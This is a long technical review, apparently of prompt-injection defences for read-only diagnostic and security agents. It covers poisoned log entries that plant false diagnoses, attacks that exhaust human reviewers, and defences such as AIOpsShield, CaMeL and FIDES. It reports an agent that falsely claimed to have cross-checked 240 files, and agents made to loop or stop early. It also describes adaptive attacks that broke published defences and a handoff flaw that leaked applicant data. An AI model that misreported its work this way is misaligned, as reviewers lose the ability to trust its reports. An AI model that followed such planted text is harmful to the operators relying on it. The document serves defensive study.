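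A model may be less likely to accept a false claim when it can check the claim against the thing described. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test by Thornton in which eight code-review models could read the code, and comments claiming that it had already passed an audit did not significantly change their verdicts. In Breitinger's own demonstration, a note on a seized disk claimed that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses, and told the reader to disregard the original label. The model, gemma-4-12b, couldn't look at the photographs because its read-only tools returned every file as text, and it reported that there were no rhinoceros pictures. This was a single run, and the model did mention the note in its answer, but an investigator could have found the error by opening either picture.

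### When two sources are independent

A second source is useful only if whoever planted the first claim couldn't easily have influenced that source too. Counting websites doesn't establish this, because one person can post under several names and one article can copy another. Asking a second research agent may not help either, since STORM and Co-STORM kept returning to 37 of the same user-written pages. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of poisoned search results, treated overlap between sources as a sign that they weren't independent, but acknowledged that this was only a substitute for reliable information about who owned the pages and where their content came from.

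Suppose the online shop's agent finds a log entry which blames the failing checkout on a faulty new version of the database. The agent could look for confirmation in several places:

| Second source | How much it confirms |
|---|---|
| A log entry from another address that says the same | Almost nothing, because one person can send requests from many addresses |
| A forum thread that blames the same version | Little, because the attacker could have written it |
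| A blog post that cites the thread | Nothing beyond the thread |
| The database supplier's list of known faults | That the fault exists, but not that it caused this failure |
| The shop's own record of when it installed the version | Whether the timing fits; if the failures began earlier, the new version didn't start them |

The last source is the most useful because outsiders can't write to it and it could prove the claim wrong. In Canale's tests, such records exposed two attacks whose cover stories had fooled Gemini 4.

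Two tools can also return matching false information. In the *AgentDrift* sessions, the false headlines agreed with the false ratings because the same attacker had written both, so an agent that compared them would have become more confident. Comparing the ratings with a separately stored copy caught the full reversal every time but missed changes of one step on the five-step scale, which still altered the recommendations considerably. This check couldn't assess headlines.

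Sometimes no second source exists yet. Schlichtkrull says this is one reason fake charities are dangerous after a disaster, when donors want to act before anyone has published reliable information. Nearly every model he tested repeated the false information in all ten of his charity scenarios. The first minutes of an outage are similar, and an engineer may reasonably want the agent's best guess. The harness can still track which inputs outsiders can write to, and mark a diagnosis as unconfirmed when only those inputs support it.

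## The reviewers: how poisoned inputs use up human attention

When a harness marks a diagnosis as unconfirmed, a reviewer still has to check it, and reviewers have limited time. An attacker can use up that time without fooling anyone, because a false alarm takes time to read even if the reviewer correctly dismisses it. Meanwhile, the proposal about a real intrusion waits in the queue. Removing the agent's write permission doesn't help, because the attacker only needs the agent to produce text or stop producing it.

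An attacker can start extra investigations, as AIOpsDoom did by causing a burst of errors, or make an investigation end in a false alarm, as some of LogInject's texts did. Poisoned input can also make a genuine proposal longer or harder to check, for instance by adding plausible leads that someone has to rule out. It can also make the agent refuse the task or repeat steps without making progress, so that a person has to investigate instead.

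### What forty false proposals do to a team of three

Suppose the online shop has three reviewers, each with 360 minutes a day for checking proposals, and a proposal takes 12 minutes on average. Together they have 1,080 minutes, enough for 90 proposals. If 60 genuine ones arrive each day, the team has 360 minutes to spare.

An attacker adds 40 false proposals a day. If the reviewers still spend 12 minutes on each proposal, ten remain unread at the end of the first day and 50 after a five-day week. If they finish them all each day, they have 10.8 minutes for each. That is only 72 seconds less, but the genuine proposals also get less time, and a hurried reviewer may well save the time by not opening the original log entry.

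False proposals lengthen delays even when the team can still check everything that arrives. A standard approximation from queueing theory gives the average time from a proposal's arrival to the reviewer's decision as 1/(capacity − arrivals). With 60 arrivals, that is 1/30 of a working day, or 12 minutes. Adding 25 false proposals raises it to 1/5 of a day, or 72 minutes.

| False proposals a day | Total a day | Average time from arrival to decision |
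|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 70 | 18 minutes |
| 20 | 80 | 36 minutes |
| 25 | 85 | 72 minutes |
| 29 | 89 | 360 minutes, a full working day |
| 40 | 100 | No stable average; the backlog grows by 10 a day |

The formula assumes that proposals arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around their average, and that reviewers neither tire nor reorder the queue. It also treats the three reviewers as one person working three times as fast. A model with three separate reviewers gives an average total time of about 17 minutes without the false proposals and 77 minutes with 25 of them, which is closer to a fourfold increase. The average wait before anyone opens a proposal rises more steeply, from about 5 minutes to 65. Delays would take weeks to reach these averages, so a one-day attack would cause less delay unless the false proposals all arrived at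 once.

The attacker can use up the reviewers' day without adding any proposals, by making the genuine ones slower to review. The 60 genuine proposals would take all 1,080 minutes if each took 18 minutes, or if 40 took the usual 12 minutes and 20 took 30. Refusals take even longer to handle. If a person needs 90 minutes to investigate something the agent refused to look at, five refusals a day would use more than the team's spare time.

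The number of false proposals matters less than how long each takes to dismiss. If a reviewer could recognise a false one in three minutes, 40 of them would take two hours of the team's time and cause no backlog. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) accounts for this time by measuring how many malicious emails an analyst finds per minute, with separate times for malicious and harmless emails. The equivalent for the shop is the number of genuine proposals checked per hour of review. Each reviewer checks five an hour when all proposals are genuine, but only three when 40 of every 100 are false and take just as long to check.

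### How carefully people check an agent's requests

Most of the evidence on approval comes from agents that ask permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

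Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers is more informative, because every tester saw one clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Tiredness or habit could explain the decline, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

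Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, because a read-only agent's proposal is more like a plan than a single command. But people also reject plans that aren't what they wanted, so the figure doesn't show that they would recognise a false diagnosis.

Showing people fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set general rules, mostly choosing to have the agent ask them. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive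 actions they saw.

Yan's study involved no attacker, and participants may have found some of the extra actions useful. Nearly all of them approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The prompts in the second group also depended on the rules each person had chosen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing fewer prompts. It is still evidence against the idea that a team can solve the problem just by reducing the number of prompts.

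The content of a request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. A read-only agent can't damage files itself, but if it recommends a command without explaining the effects, the reviewer is equally uninformed.

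Direct evidence on fatigue is limited. In November 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* still listed as a hypothesis the idea that developers check requests less closely as a session goes on.

### False alarms and analysts' accuracy

Security analysts have faced too many alerts for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 works on the subject. It describes analysts who cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or reading only those that a tool rates as severe, which leaves blind spots that an intruder can use. In one large organisation, only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. The review mainly cites analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners to support the claim that analysts' decisions get worse under this load.

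*Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an older experiment that tested the effect of false alarms directly. In 2019, 51 people each classified 50 simulated alerts, of which 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other. The group with fewer false alarms worked 39% faster, and its precision (the share of alerts a person called real that were real) was about 60% higher.

The precision result is weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly accepts 20% of false alarms would have a precision of 82% in the first group and 42% in the second, with no change in skill or attention, because the second group has more false alarms. The slower work is therefore clearer evidence that false alarms do harm, and it would make the shop's backlog grow faster than calculated.

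### Whether people notice a poisoned answer

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks to complete with an agent the researchers had compromised. One task was to choose the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained a hidden note that changed the agent's ranking. Each participant completed three of nine scenarios and then answered questions about whether anything had seemed unusual.

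Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong when the only protection was a notice at the start. That rose to 20% when a reminder accompanied every answer and 25% when an alert interrupted the work at the suspicious output. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. In most scenarios the attack needed only a misleading answer to succeed, so these results largely apply to read-only agents too.

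The benefit of the warnings is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes, with about 100 people per group in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the results table. Li and colleagues also conclude that technical experts can be more vulnerable than other people. Among participants who saw only the initial notice, 6.8% of experts and 9.6% of the others noticed something. That difference amounts to a few people and could easily be chance, but these figures give no reason to think that expertise protects anyone.

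The participants came from a paid research site and were trying to finish a task. A reviewer whose job is to question an agent's proposals would probably do better. The 15 readers who missed the planted steps in Kao and colleagues' README files had a different task, which was to check documents for clarity.

None of these studies measured a review team while an attacker was filling its queue. The argument that overload leads to missed incidents therefore relies on calculations and on evidence from similar situations. The delay calculations are fairly solid, but nobody knows how much accuracy a real team would lose.

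### When the agent refuses, loops or stops early

A model can resist planted text and still fail to finish its task. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, a note on a personal website, records a case from June 2026. A visitor opened one of the site's tools with an extra parameter in the web address containing an instruction to disregard earlier ones. The tool ignored the parameter, but the server logged the whole address. When an AI agent later searched the log, the phrase triggered a safety filter and the session ended in a refusal.

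The note describes this as a false positive rather than an attack, and doesn't name the model. A single case can't show how often refusals happen. But it suggests that direct orders, which almost never changed a model's verdict in Pandey and Bhujang's and Canale's tests, could still stop a model from reading a log. If an intruder included such an order in an attack request, any refusal would affect the log entries that somebody needed to examine. A team that tests only whether its model obeys planted orders would count the refusal as a success.

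The harness should report a refusal as an unfinished investigation and identify the entry that caused it. A person can then examine that entry and let the agent continue with the rest, which might take minutes instead of an hour and a half.

There is more evidence for loops and early endings, though it concerns older agents. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, planted text on a test website and asked web-browsing agents to summarise or analyse its pages. One agent, OpenOperator, kept refreshing a page for several minutes to try to load more content, and then crashed. *Mind the Web* also describes text that persuades an agent that its task is finished or that it must stop at once.

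Denial-of-service and phishing attacks together succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, with 20 trials per combination of attack and model. Shapira and colleagues give no separate rate for early endings. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are much less capable than the models of December 2026. Both attacks require only read permission, so they apply to read-only agents.

A time limit stops a loop, but then someone has to take over the investigation or start it again. An investigation that stops too early is harder to catch because the agent delivers an answer as usual. Of the defences Shapira and colleagues propose, only injection detection, further training and asking several models cover early stopping.

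Safeguards can also hand work back to people. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic says that a run with nobody present ends instead. The check that blocks actions doesn't cover file reads, so a purely read-only agent would seldom reach the limit. It does cover web fetches, so planted text might interrupt a research agent.

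### Limits and grouping

The simplest protection is to limit how many investigations one source can start, whether the source is a network address, a customer account or a person filing tickets. This works best where new identities are hard to get. On a public website, an attacker can send requests from many addresses, and thousands of customers may share one address through a mobile network.

A limit can also hide a real incident, because an attacker could reach it with trivial errors and then send the request that matters. The harness should hold items over the limit rather than delete them, show reviewers how many are waiting, and release any held item that involves a machine or staff account not seen in the earlier ones.

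Grouping duplicates saves more time. If the shop's 40 false proposals all concern the same error, the harness can present them as one, and the average delay returns to just over 12 minutes. Shapira and colleagues point out that slight variations can get past a check for repeated actions, and they are likely to get past a check for repeated proposals too.

A worse failure of grouping is that a reviewer who opens one example and dismisses the group also dismisses everything else in it. If the harness groups items by error text that visitors can write, an intruder can choose wording that puts a real attack among 40 harmless errors. Grouping by fields that the company's own systems fill in, such as the server and the account that ran the command, makes this harder. A dismissed group should also reopen when an item arrives with a different server or account.

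### Making each proposal quicker to check

A proposal is quicker to check if every claim links to the log entry or measurement behind it. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a small experiment in which analysts classified 65.4% of alerts correctly by themselves and 86.5% when a tool pointed them to the relevant evidence. Their average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. Just over half recognised a false alarm as false with the tool, compared with none without it. A second version of the tool brought no improvement, possibly because participants always used it last.

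No attacker had written any of the evidence in that experiment. A link to a poisoned entry leads the reviewer to text that supports the false claim, so the link helps only if the reviewer notices that an outsider could have written that text.

The harness should produce the links and a list of what the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it had "cross-checked" 240 files but had never opened 219 of them. It missed all three planted faults. No attack was involved, but an investigation cut short by poisoned text could look just as complete. If the harness reported "21 of 240 files opened", the reviewer would see the gap immediately.

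*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that long records of an agent's actions and reasoning don't necessarily make oversight easier. It suggests showing the important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used. For the shop, that could mean showing the agent's conclusion, the two or three entries it depends on and the recommended change, with a link to everything else.

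Text from outsiders should also look different from the agent's own words, for instance in a shaded box labelled with its source. The reviewer would then see that an apparent scanner report arrived in a stranger's browser identifier. None of the studies above tested this. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' experiment, in which four in five people noticed nothing even with a constant reminder. If half of every proposal is shaded, reviewers will probably stop noticing the shading, so the harness should reserve it for passages the conclusion relies on.

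### Ranking by consequence

Reviewers should give most of their time to the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited. A person who receives five requests can read each one carefully, while a person on their three-hundredth is likely to approve anything. When reviewers rank a read-only agent's findings, they have to consider both the risk of accepting a harmful repair and the risk of ignoring a real intrusion. A recommendation to widen an account's permissions belongs near the top, and so does a "harmless" verdict on a server that holds payment data.

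Ordinary software should calculate each proposal's rank in the review queue from the recommended change and the systems involved. If the rank depends on the model's own severity rating, planted text can move a proposal down the queue, as some of the cover stories in Choi and colleagues' malware tests would have done. An attacker can still fill the top of the queue with false alarms about important systems. The team then needs more reviewers for a while, because it would be unsafe to rank those proposals lower or spend less time on each one.

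A team should judge any of these changes by both analyst workload and missed attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that a system that dismissed every alert would send analysts no work but miss every attack. Missed attacks are hard to count outside a test because nobody looks at the alerts the system dismissed.

Random checks of unread proposals give a rough estimate of what ranking and grouping miss. Suppose ranking and grouping leave 40 of the shop's proposals unread each day. Checking nine of them at random would take 108 minutes, less than a third of the team's spare time on a normal day. If one of the 40 were a real incident, the sample would have a 22.5% chance of including it. The checks would therefore reveal a recurring type of missed incident within a week or two, but would usually miss an intrusion that appeared only once.

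## AIOpsShield and other filters that remove outsiders' text from logs

Removing outsiders' text from logs should keep many false diagnoses from reaching a reviewer, because an agent can't repeat text it never reads. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that does this, AIOpsShield, to defend against their own attack, AIOpsDoom. In each log entry, the filter puts neutral labels in place of the parts that outsiders can write. It does this without judging whether the text is malicious, so a believable false diagnosis is no more likely to get through than a crude command. Injection detectors, which have to make that judgment, missed nearly all of AIOpsDoom's texts.

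### From a marker to a label

The operator sets up the filter before putting the agent to work:

1. AIOpsDoom's crawler records the requests that the site accepts, and the operator can add any that it missed.
2. The tool sends altered versions of these requests, as AIOpsDoom does, but with a unique marker in place of the false explanation.
3. The tool collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including versions with different capitalisation or a common encoding.
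4. For each kind of entry that contains the marker, the tool derives a template, which separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. It labels the part that held the marker as untrusted.

Security engineers call this taint analysis, because it follows outside input through a system to see where it ends up.

Ordinary code derives the templates for entries in a strict format. For looser messages, a language model writes a pattern that matches the entry and names each variable part. Real attack text may contain characters that the marker doesn't, so the tool replaces the marker with five different strings of random characters and prompts the model for one pattern that fits all five versions. It then tests the pattern and prompts the model again if the pattern fails.

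Once the agent is running, the filter checks everything it requests against the templates. The shortened entry below comes from the social network in the study, with the attacker's words described in brackets:

`[error] login.lua:51: User login failure: User: [false cause and harmful repair] is not registered, referrer: "[the same text again]"`

The agent receives this instead:

`[error] login.lua:51: User login failure: User: User#12 is not registered, referrer: "Referrer_url#16"`

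The agent can still see that a login failed, which part of the program reported it, and that the user doesn't exist. The same text always gets the same label, such as "User#12", even in later investigations, so the agent can tell one unknown user who failed to log in 500 times from 500 different ones. The stored log doesn't change, and a reviewer can look up the text that a label replaced.

The method relies on three properties of telemetry. A program can produce only a limited set of entry formats, which the operator can list in advance. The entries have enough structure for software to separate the outsider's words from the developer's. Finally, an agent rarely needs the outsider's words to find a fault. Koetzle and Pasquini consider the first two easy to verify but concede that the third "isn't obvious", so the researchers tested it.

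### The repeated attacks

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. The researchers then repeated the AIOpsDoom attacks with the filter in place, and none succeeded. Like the original results, this one also applies to read-only agents.

The researchers did not redesign the attacks to get around AIOpsShield. The filter is set up using AIOpsDoom's own crawler and requests, so the attacks used entry points that it had already found. The test confirms that the templates work on those entry points, but gives little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who knows about it and looks for others. The researchers later softened their claim about the filter. The August 2025 version of their paper states that it "would prevent any form of untrusted input" from outsiders reaching the telemetry, while the conference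 version adds "potentially" and advises checking the patterns by hand.

The filter also removes only text, so an attacker can still cause hundreds of errors that the agent has to explain. The paper doesn't report what agents using the filter concluded about the bad requests, so some may have raised false alarms that a reviewer would have to dismiss.

### The effect on diagnosis

To measure what the agent loses, Pasquini and colleagues gave it 12 tasks involving real faults and no attack. They used the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 and ran each task three times with the filter and three times without. Grouping their results by type of task gives these totals:

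| Task | Solved without the filter | Solved with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is wrong | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Locate the faulty part | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Identify the cause | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Repair the fault | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

One lost run could easily be chance. But the agent never identified a cause even without the filter, so the test could not have revealed any harm to root-cause analysis, which is much of what a read-only agent is for. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and an unregistered database user, and neither involves outsiders' text. They ran only on the social network and the hotel site, not on the shop, where the filter needed the most templates.

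Later work repeats the conclusion without these limits. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this kind of filter blocked the attacks "without hurting normal performance", but the evidence supports that only for two faults and one older model.

### How text could get past the filter

The filter covers only the entry points that the setup reached, and an attacker needs only one that it missed. Pasquini and colleagues rightly argue that the operator has the advantage, because the operator can read the source code and an attacker usually can't. But some entry points are hard to trigger in a test. A customer's delivery address might first appear in a log when an overnight job fails to print the label, hours after the tool has finished searching for its marker. Other messages may appear only when an outside payment service is down.

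If a software update changes "is not registered" to "does not exist" in a log message, the old template no longer matches and the whole entry reaches the agent, including the attacker's text. An operator should therefore repeat the setup for every release, including updates to third-party software that writes to the same logs. The paper doesn't test how quickly templates go out of date.

Patterns can also fail on unusual input. The researchers acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure that a pattern can capture. Their published example may also have a weakness, because its username pattern stops at a line break. If a program logged a username containing a line break unchanged, the entry might split into two lines that match no template.

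All these failures have the same result because AIOpsShield passes on anything it doesn't recognise. Withholding unrecognised entries would be safer, but a new kind of fault often produces a new kind of message, which may be the best clue in an outage. A reasonable compromise would be to give the agent only the time, service and severity of an unrecognised entry, and the reviewer a link to the full text.

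The filter doesn't protect against poisoned tickets, documentation or tools either. On CyberWire, Pasquini recommended combining it with limits on what the agent can do.

### When the removed text caused the fault

Suppose the shop's checkout crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The raw log would show failures for O'Brien, D'Angelo and O'Neill, and an engineer might spot the pattern at once. The filtered log would show failures for User#31, User#58 and User#77, without the apostrophes, so the agent might well blame the database instead.

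The hobbyist's "TeapotBrowser" would cause less trouble. Every failed request would have the same label, perhaps UserAgent#12, so the agent could report that one browser identifier accounts for all the failures and leave the reviewer to look it up. But the page address is tainted too, and if the filter replaced "/checkout" with a label, the agent wouldn't know which page was failing. The operator could avoid this by having the filter keep any address that exactly matches one of the site's own pages.

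Ordinary code could also add a few facts about the removed text, such as "User#31 (7 characters, includes an apostrophe)". An attacker could influence these facts but could hardly use them to recommend a repair. The character count would also expose many attacks, since few real usernames are 150 characters long. Nobody has tested this addition.

Such a warning would be useful because removing planted text also hides the attack from the agent. Without the filter, the agent often recognised standard injection phrasings as malicious. Canale found that planted orders sometimes made models more suspicious. When every field the attacker could write contained orders, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite escalated three cases that it would otherwise have closed, and Gemini 4 labelled some of the cases malicious. The Flash-Lite result may be due to chance, because about 10% of verdicts changed anyway.

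Hiding the text is a bigger problem in security logs. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) notes that analysts typically need to reason about the lines an attacker wrote, and treats removing them as optional. If somebody types database commands into the shop's search box, a filter that turns them into "SearchTerm#9" removes the evidence of the attack. Two designs from 2026 therefore keep the text and protect the agent in other ways.

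### Separating the provider's fields from the client's

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, July 2026) describes an agent that investigates intruders in Amazon's cloud. The operator creates a decoy storage area with tempting file names that no employee has reason to open, and the agent investigates anyone who opens it. The agent's tools can only look things up, so the design applies directly to read-only agents.

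Manivannan and Alharthi divide the fields of each access record by who determines their content:

| Source | Fields |
|---|---|
| The cloud provider | Time, network address, access key, account, storage area, type of action, error code |
| The client | File name, browser or program identifier |

Software then groups the records into sessions using only the address, access key, account and storage area, so an intruder can't change the grouping by writing different text. The intruder could still change it by switching addresses or waiting. A session ends after 15 minutes without activity, and in a test with a 20-minute pause, the system reported one intrusion as two incidents.

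This separation needs no marker test, because the provider uses the same fields for every customer, so the operator can classify them once. It is less useful for an application's own logs, where a single message often mixes the developer's words with a visitor's.

The client's text still reaches the model. Manivannan and Alharthi want the final report to include it, because "suppressing evidence is its own failure". They propose shortening it, neutralising any formatting and putting it in a marked region that the model should treat as data. But they have built only the grouping, and none of their ten test scenarios contained planted text, so nobody knows how well the full design would resist an attack. Similar markings gave only limited protection in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

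### Screening the text and limiting the actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, October 2026) presents a security assistant that screens log text before analysing it. A model first classifies the text by whether it only describes an attack, such as a failed login, or contains instructions for an AI. If it contains instructions, the analysing model never receives it. Another check scans the answer for private data.

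The researchers tested the screening layer on 200 hostile entries and 1,000 harmless ones, using Phi-4, a small open-weight model from December 2024. Without the layer, the model detected 25.0% of the hostile entries. With it, detection rose to 94.5%, and the system blocked one harmless entry (0.1%).

These figures provide little evidence about false diagnoses, because the hostile entries came from collections of prompts meant to make chatbots misbehave. The researchers placed these prompts inside realistic log entries and sometimes disguised them. Such text looks out of place in a log, whereas AIOpsDoom's explanations resemble ordinary advice. Ten of the 11 entries that got through were requests the screening model classed as ambiguous, which suggests that a plausible false cause might get through too. A log's format can also hide planted commands, as Shah found with other detectors.

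The screening also raised the median time per entry from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each harmless entry passes through three model calls. At that speed, processing 1,000 entries one at a time would take almost four hours. Letting a smaller model decide which entries needed full screening cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

Blocking a log entry, like a refusal, can hide evidence of an attack from the assistant. The system that Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues describe in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) partly addresses this. Its first filter moves known attack phrases into a separate field and keeps the rest of the alert, and the system reports blocked attempts to analysts. They acknowledge that fixed patterns miss attacks in less familiar wording.

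Koutidis and colleagues also restrict which actions the assistant can propose. It can propose blocking an address, stopping a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script that the operator prepared. Other software checks the details and turns the choice into a command. AIOpsDoom's downgrade isn't on the list, so the assistant couldn't propose it as an action unless the operator had prepared a script for it.

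Limiting the assistant to a short list of permitted actions protects a read-only agent's reviewers less than it seems to, because the assistant's written analysis is unrestricted and could still recommend the downgrade. A permitted action can also be wrong. In a live test, the assistant should have disabled a compromised account, but four times it proposed blocking the intruder's address instead. In another case it chose the right action, stopping a process, but named the wrong target, which the software's checks would have rejected. For an agent that diagnoses faults, a short list would also exclude many good repairs, since returning to an earlier version is often the correct one.

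### Why the method doesn't suit documentation

A log entry still makes sense without the outsider's words because a developer wrote the rest of the sentence. Documentation and retrieved passages have no such surrounding text. If a filter replaced a README's setup steps with "Instructions#4", the agent could not explain how to install the project. Pasquini and colleagues accept this limit, and describe outside text as "critical and irreplaceable" when a model answers questions from a collection of documents.

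Error reports and tickets fall in between. Anyone with a site's public Sentry key can submit an entirely made-up error, so the marker would appear throughout the report and the filter would leave little more than its arrival time. A support ticket has some reliable fields, such as the customer number that the shop's system adds, but the agent can't investigate the complaint without reading the customer's description. The marker test is still worth running on these sources because it identifies the passages the harness should label as an outsider's words when they appear in a proposal.

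## CaMeL and related designs: limiting what poisoned text can affect

An agent needs the text that outsiders write in a README or a support ticket, so a filter like AIOpsShield can't simply remove it. Several groups instead assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and design agents to try to limit what the model can do when that happens. These designs are good at stopping forbidden queries and leaks, but much weaker at keeping answers correct.

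### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for that assumption in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

All 12 defences depended on a model resisting or recognising an attack. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model further, and others used detectors or hidden test tasks. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the input by source, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Google's Model Armor failed more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard failed 71% of the time.

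The automated attacks on detectors had the advantage of receiving the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider could get similar feedback by practising on their own copy of an open-source detector. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

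*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that rules enforced outside the model resist attacks better than defences that rely on the model. It tested nine set-ups against an AI attacker that learned from each response. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets, but none leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the output. Code can search an answer for a known password, but a false diagnosis contains no known string to search for.

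In a small test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that one defence outside the model allowed 4.2% of ordinary attacks and 2.6% of adapted ones. It left testing CaMeL, the best-known design of this type, for future work.

### One model that plans and one that reads

Willison proposed the basic arrangement in 2023. A planner model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text written by outsiders. That text goes to a reader model, which has no tools. When the task requires information from a ticket, the reader extracts it, and ordinary software stores the result under a name such as `answer1`. The planner can pass `answer1` to a tool without receiving its contents. A command planted in the ticket therefore reaches only the reader, which can't carry it out.

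CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planner write its entire plan as a program before any tool runs. If an engineer at the online shop asks for a summary of the last hour's checkout errors, the program might look like this:

```
entries = search_logs("checkout", hours=1)
summary = reader("Summarise these errors", entries)
show(summary, to="engineer")
```

Software then runs the program line by line and labels each value with its origin and permitted readers. Here, `entries` comes from a log that outsiders can write to, and only the shop's engineers may read it. The summary inherits both labels because it derives from `entries`. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the operator's rules. A rule about permitted readers would block a call that emailed the summary to a customer.

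Planted text can't add a step to the program, but it can influence which branch runs if the program has branches. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL against an attack in which text in a public database makes an agent query a private one. The attack failed in all five trials, and the agents still answered ordinary questions correctly. CaMeL prevented a query, so the result also applies to read-only agents.

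### Fewer attacks, but fewer finished tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, also ran a larger test based on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. They divided each task among several agents and tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adapted attacks might.

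All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL happened when one agent passed work to another. The first agent had treated a value as untrusted, but then put it in its instructions to the next agent, whose planner treated it as a user's request. In one demonstration, text planted in a database of job applicants reached a notification agent this way, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same failure occurred when Cursor accepted the poisoned analysis from Sentry's agent. When the researchers made agents pass untrusted values separately, so that the next planner couldn't read them, no attack succeeded.

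Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On 112 multi-step professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing it.

Those figures cover only the fixed plan, because the researchers had set no rules about who may receive data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with such rules. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models, about half as many as without the rules. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers present alternatives to CaMeL, so their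 authors had a reason to look for its weaknesses, but their results are consistent.

CaMeL's protection also depends on the agent's tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a CaMeL-style control to shell commands and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. A likely reason is that a single shell command can do almost anything, so a plan that permits shell commands rules out very little.

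### FIDES: choosing the next step after each result

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the planner can choose its next step after each result. It hides a result from the planner only when the result is less trusted than the conversation so far (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The planner can open the hidden text, but this makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. The software then refuses any tool call that the operator allows only in a trusted conversation.

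The planner can also have the reader answer yes or no, or choose from a list. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to hold a planted command, so the operator may let the planner see it and continue as normal.

On AgentDojo, the researchers counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and none against FIDES with its rules on. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

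| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

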